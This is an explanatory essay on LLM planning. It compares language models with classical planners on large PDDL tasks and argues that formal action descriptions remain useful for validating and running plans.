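Corrêa and colleagues gave language models PDDL files to solve without any help. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the models could not have seen the solutions in training. The tasks are far larger than PlanBench's, whose Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and can take more than 1,000 steps.

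Each model got one attempt at each task and could not use tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. VAL checked every answer. The three classical planners used for comparison were LAMA and two winners of the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and Scorpion Maidu, the best of the planners, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than the planner LAMA. GPT-3.5 had solved none of the same tasks and GPT-4.1 only 20. The researchers then replaced every name in the files with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 fell to 152 and GPT-4.1 to zero.

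| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Best of the three planners | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 31 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 34 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
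| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 38 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 253 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

With the normal names, planners still do better in Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and Transport. In Rovers, LAMA solved more than twice as many tasks as Gemini. The overall lead of 11 tasks is small for a single attempt at each task, and a user who ran all three planners would have solved at least 253. But the two approaches have such different strengths that neither makes the other redundant. Someone who knew in advance whether to use Gemini or one of the planners for each domain would have solved 282.

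The test with random names is stronger evidence than the small lead. Gemini's written reasoning shows that, despite the random names, it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never the other four domains. It lost a net seven tasks in each group. If recognition had kept its score up, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it did not recognise.

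These results have two major caveats. The planners ran on one processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds, whereas language models need clusters of specialised chips. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory. The experiment also counted any valid plan as a success, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and built the required stacks from scratch, which can take many unnecessary moves. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

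Newer models have overtaken Gemini 3.1 Pro, but there seem to be no published results for them on PDDL tasks of this size. The closest evidence is from *MindTopo* (2026), a set of puzzles about spatial relations such as knots and enclosures. GPT-6 Astra scored 49.8% on its planning tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.2%. On the easy planning tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 81.9% and people scored 99.9%. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Gemini suggests that it would do well on PDDL tasks too, but *MindTopo* scores may not predict PDDL results, since Gemini beat the competition winners on PDDL tasks despite its low score here.

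### "No explicit plan, so no planning"

An agent without a to-do list, such as a newer coding agent with its to-do tool turned off, may still be planning. To conclude that it isn't, we would have to assume both that it has no plan anyone could find and that planning requires such a plan.

Even the first is doubtful for the models in this experiment. They had no tools or files, but they reasoned before answering, and Gemini's reasoning sometimes reached the 65,536-token limit on tasks with random names. That text may well have contained part of a plan, or of a search for one.

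Kambhampati and colleagues argue for something like the second premise. They point out that a language model takes the same time to produce each token whatever the question, but principled reasoning takes longer on harder problems, so the model can't be doing it on its own. The fixed time per token limits what a model can work out in a single token, but a model can write more tokens when a problem is harder, as Gemini did when the problems no longer had meaningful names. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate this reply and object that step-by-step reasoning changes the original prompt or training. That is true, but the models people now use are trained to reason this way.

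*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) makes the related argument that language models are brittle on problems with many possible states because they perform no explicit search through combinations of actions. In the paper's experiment, replacing all the names in 40 Blocksworld problems cut Qwen 2.5 72B's success rate from 67.5% to 40.0%. The result does not carry over to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost only 14 of its 245 tasks.

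Many large problems don't require a search, contrary to another assumption in the argument. In Blocksworld, for example, putting every block on the table and then building upwards works for 5 blocks or 477. Chen and colleagues' policies choose each action without looking ahead, and they solved all 90 problems in six of the ten domains. They solved none in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner stays there, or in Floortile, where robots cannot cross painted tiles. Looking ahead matters more in domains like these, where an early mistake can be permanent.

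Whether following a reliable recipe counts as planning depends on the definition. Carlsmith's judges a system by its behaviour, so it doesn't require a particular method. Without a written plan, a supervisor has nothing to read or edit, but the model may still be planning. Looking inside the network could reveal more. Okcu and colleagues found that a model's choice had usually settled hundreds of tokens before the model committed to it in text. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) tests whether a model's activations encode which facts about the blocks are true. If they do, that would be evidence that the model stores the state of the blocks, but not that it stores a plan.

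### "An explicit plan, so planning"

The inference that a system with a written plan must be planning assumes either that the system arrived at the plan by working out what its actions would lead to, or that the plan controls what the system does next.

GPT-4 in 2023 is a counterexample to the first assumption. Liu, Jiang and colleagues report that it wrote a plan for every problem they gave it, but that most of these plans were impossible to carry out because it ignored preconditions, such as the need to wash a shot glass before using it again. Kambhampati and colleagues suspect that many early claims about planning rested on plans that nobody meant to execute. A generic wedding plan, for example, can look excellent if nobody has to carry it out.

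Kumar and Rana's method tests the second assumption, because it produces an unusually complete description before the plan. They call this description a commitment that constrains all later reasoning. But only the second prompt connects the description to the plan, by asking the model to keep to what it wrote. Agents often fail to carry out even their own plans in full.

If we deleted "the test has passed" from the requirements for submitting a fix, the planner in LLM+P would no longer need to include Validate. In Model-First Reasoning, the language model might include it anyway, because programmers normally test their work, or might have left it out even with the requirement in place. Only an experiment like this could show how far the description determines the plan.

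Kumar and Rana present much weaker evidence. They picked examples from tasks such as scheduling medication and rated constraint violations as "low" with their method, "medium-low" with ReAct and "medium" with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They did the rating themselves and give no counts. Even if the plans were better, the extra thinking in the first phase alone might have improved them.

The method produces a list of preconditions and effects that people can inspect. This list counts as an action model, which most scaffolds lack. If the language model wrote the list in PDDL, the plan validator VAL could check in a few seconds whether the plan obeys it.

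### What still needs the operators

A language model that can solve planning tasks by itself still doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and the plan validator VAL identified which ones. Checking a plan takes little computation, even when the plan was hard to find. An ordinary laptop can check GPT-5's longest valid plan, which has 1,729 steps for a lift in Miconic. But the checking program needs formally defined operators. If the task is described only in English, another language model or a person has to check the plan.

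A planner can also prove that no plan exists by searching every state it can reach. In tests by Goebel and Zips, o1 sometimes answered that a problem had no solution, but that answer was not a proof. Some planners can also guarantee that a plan has the lowest possible cost. In a demonstration by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, a robot had to put away a bottle and throw out a can. In GPT-4's own plan, the robot took the bottle to the pantry and then went back for the can, at a cost of 31. The planner found a route that dealt with the can on the way, at a cost of 22, and showed that no plan had a lower cost.

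Operators also help predict how hard a problem will be. Debnath and colleagues used a classical estimate computed as if actions never made any fact false. Across three domains, its difficulty rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with rankings by shortest-plan length, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A neural network they built for the same purpose reached 0.40. Their problems were small, with shortest plans of at most 12 steps.

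Operators can be wrong, but people can test them in ways that they can't test a model's unstated knowledge. A reviewer might spot that the faulty `submit` above requires `test-written` instead of `tests-pass`. A program could also find the fault, without being told where to look, by deleting Validate from the file and running the planner with the goal of submitting a fix. With correct operators, the planner finds no plan, because only Validate makes `tests-pass` true. With the faulty one, it returns Locate, Reproduce, Patch, Submit, which shows that the file allows an untested fix to be submitted. Other formal parts that a model writes can be tested too. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) uses Rust for both the task description and the heuristic, so that engineers can debug and test them like any other code.

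Correct operators are also useful once there is a plan. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro returns Locate, Reproduce, Patch, Validate, Submit for the discount bug. A program could use the operators to turn this list into a triangle table. PLANEX could then run the plan as it would one from STRIPS, and call Gemini for a new plan when no kernel is true. Without the operators, somebody would have to describe each new situation accurately to Gemini and then check its answer.

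Strong language models can thus replace the search for a plan much more easily than they can replace the description of the actions. They also make that description easier to write, as PDDLCoder shows, which partly answers the old objection that formal models take too much work. The remaining work is to make sure the description matches the task and to keep the stored state up to date while the plan runs.
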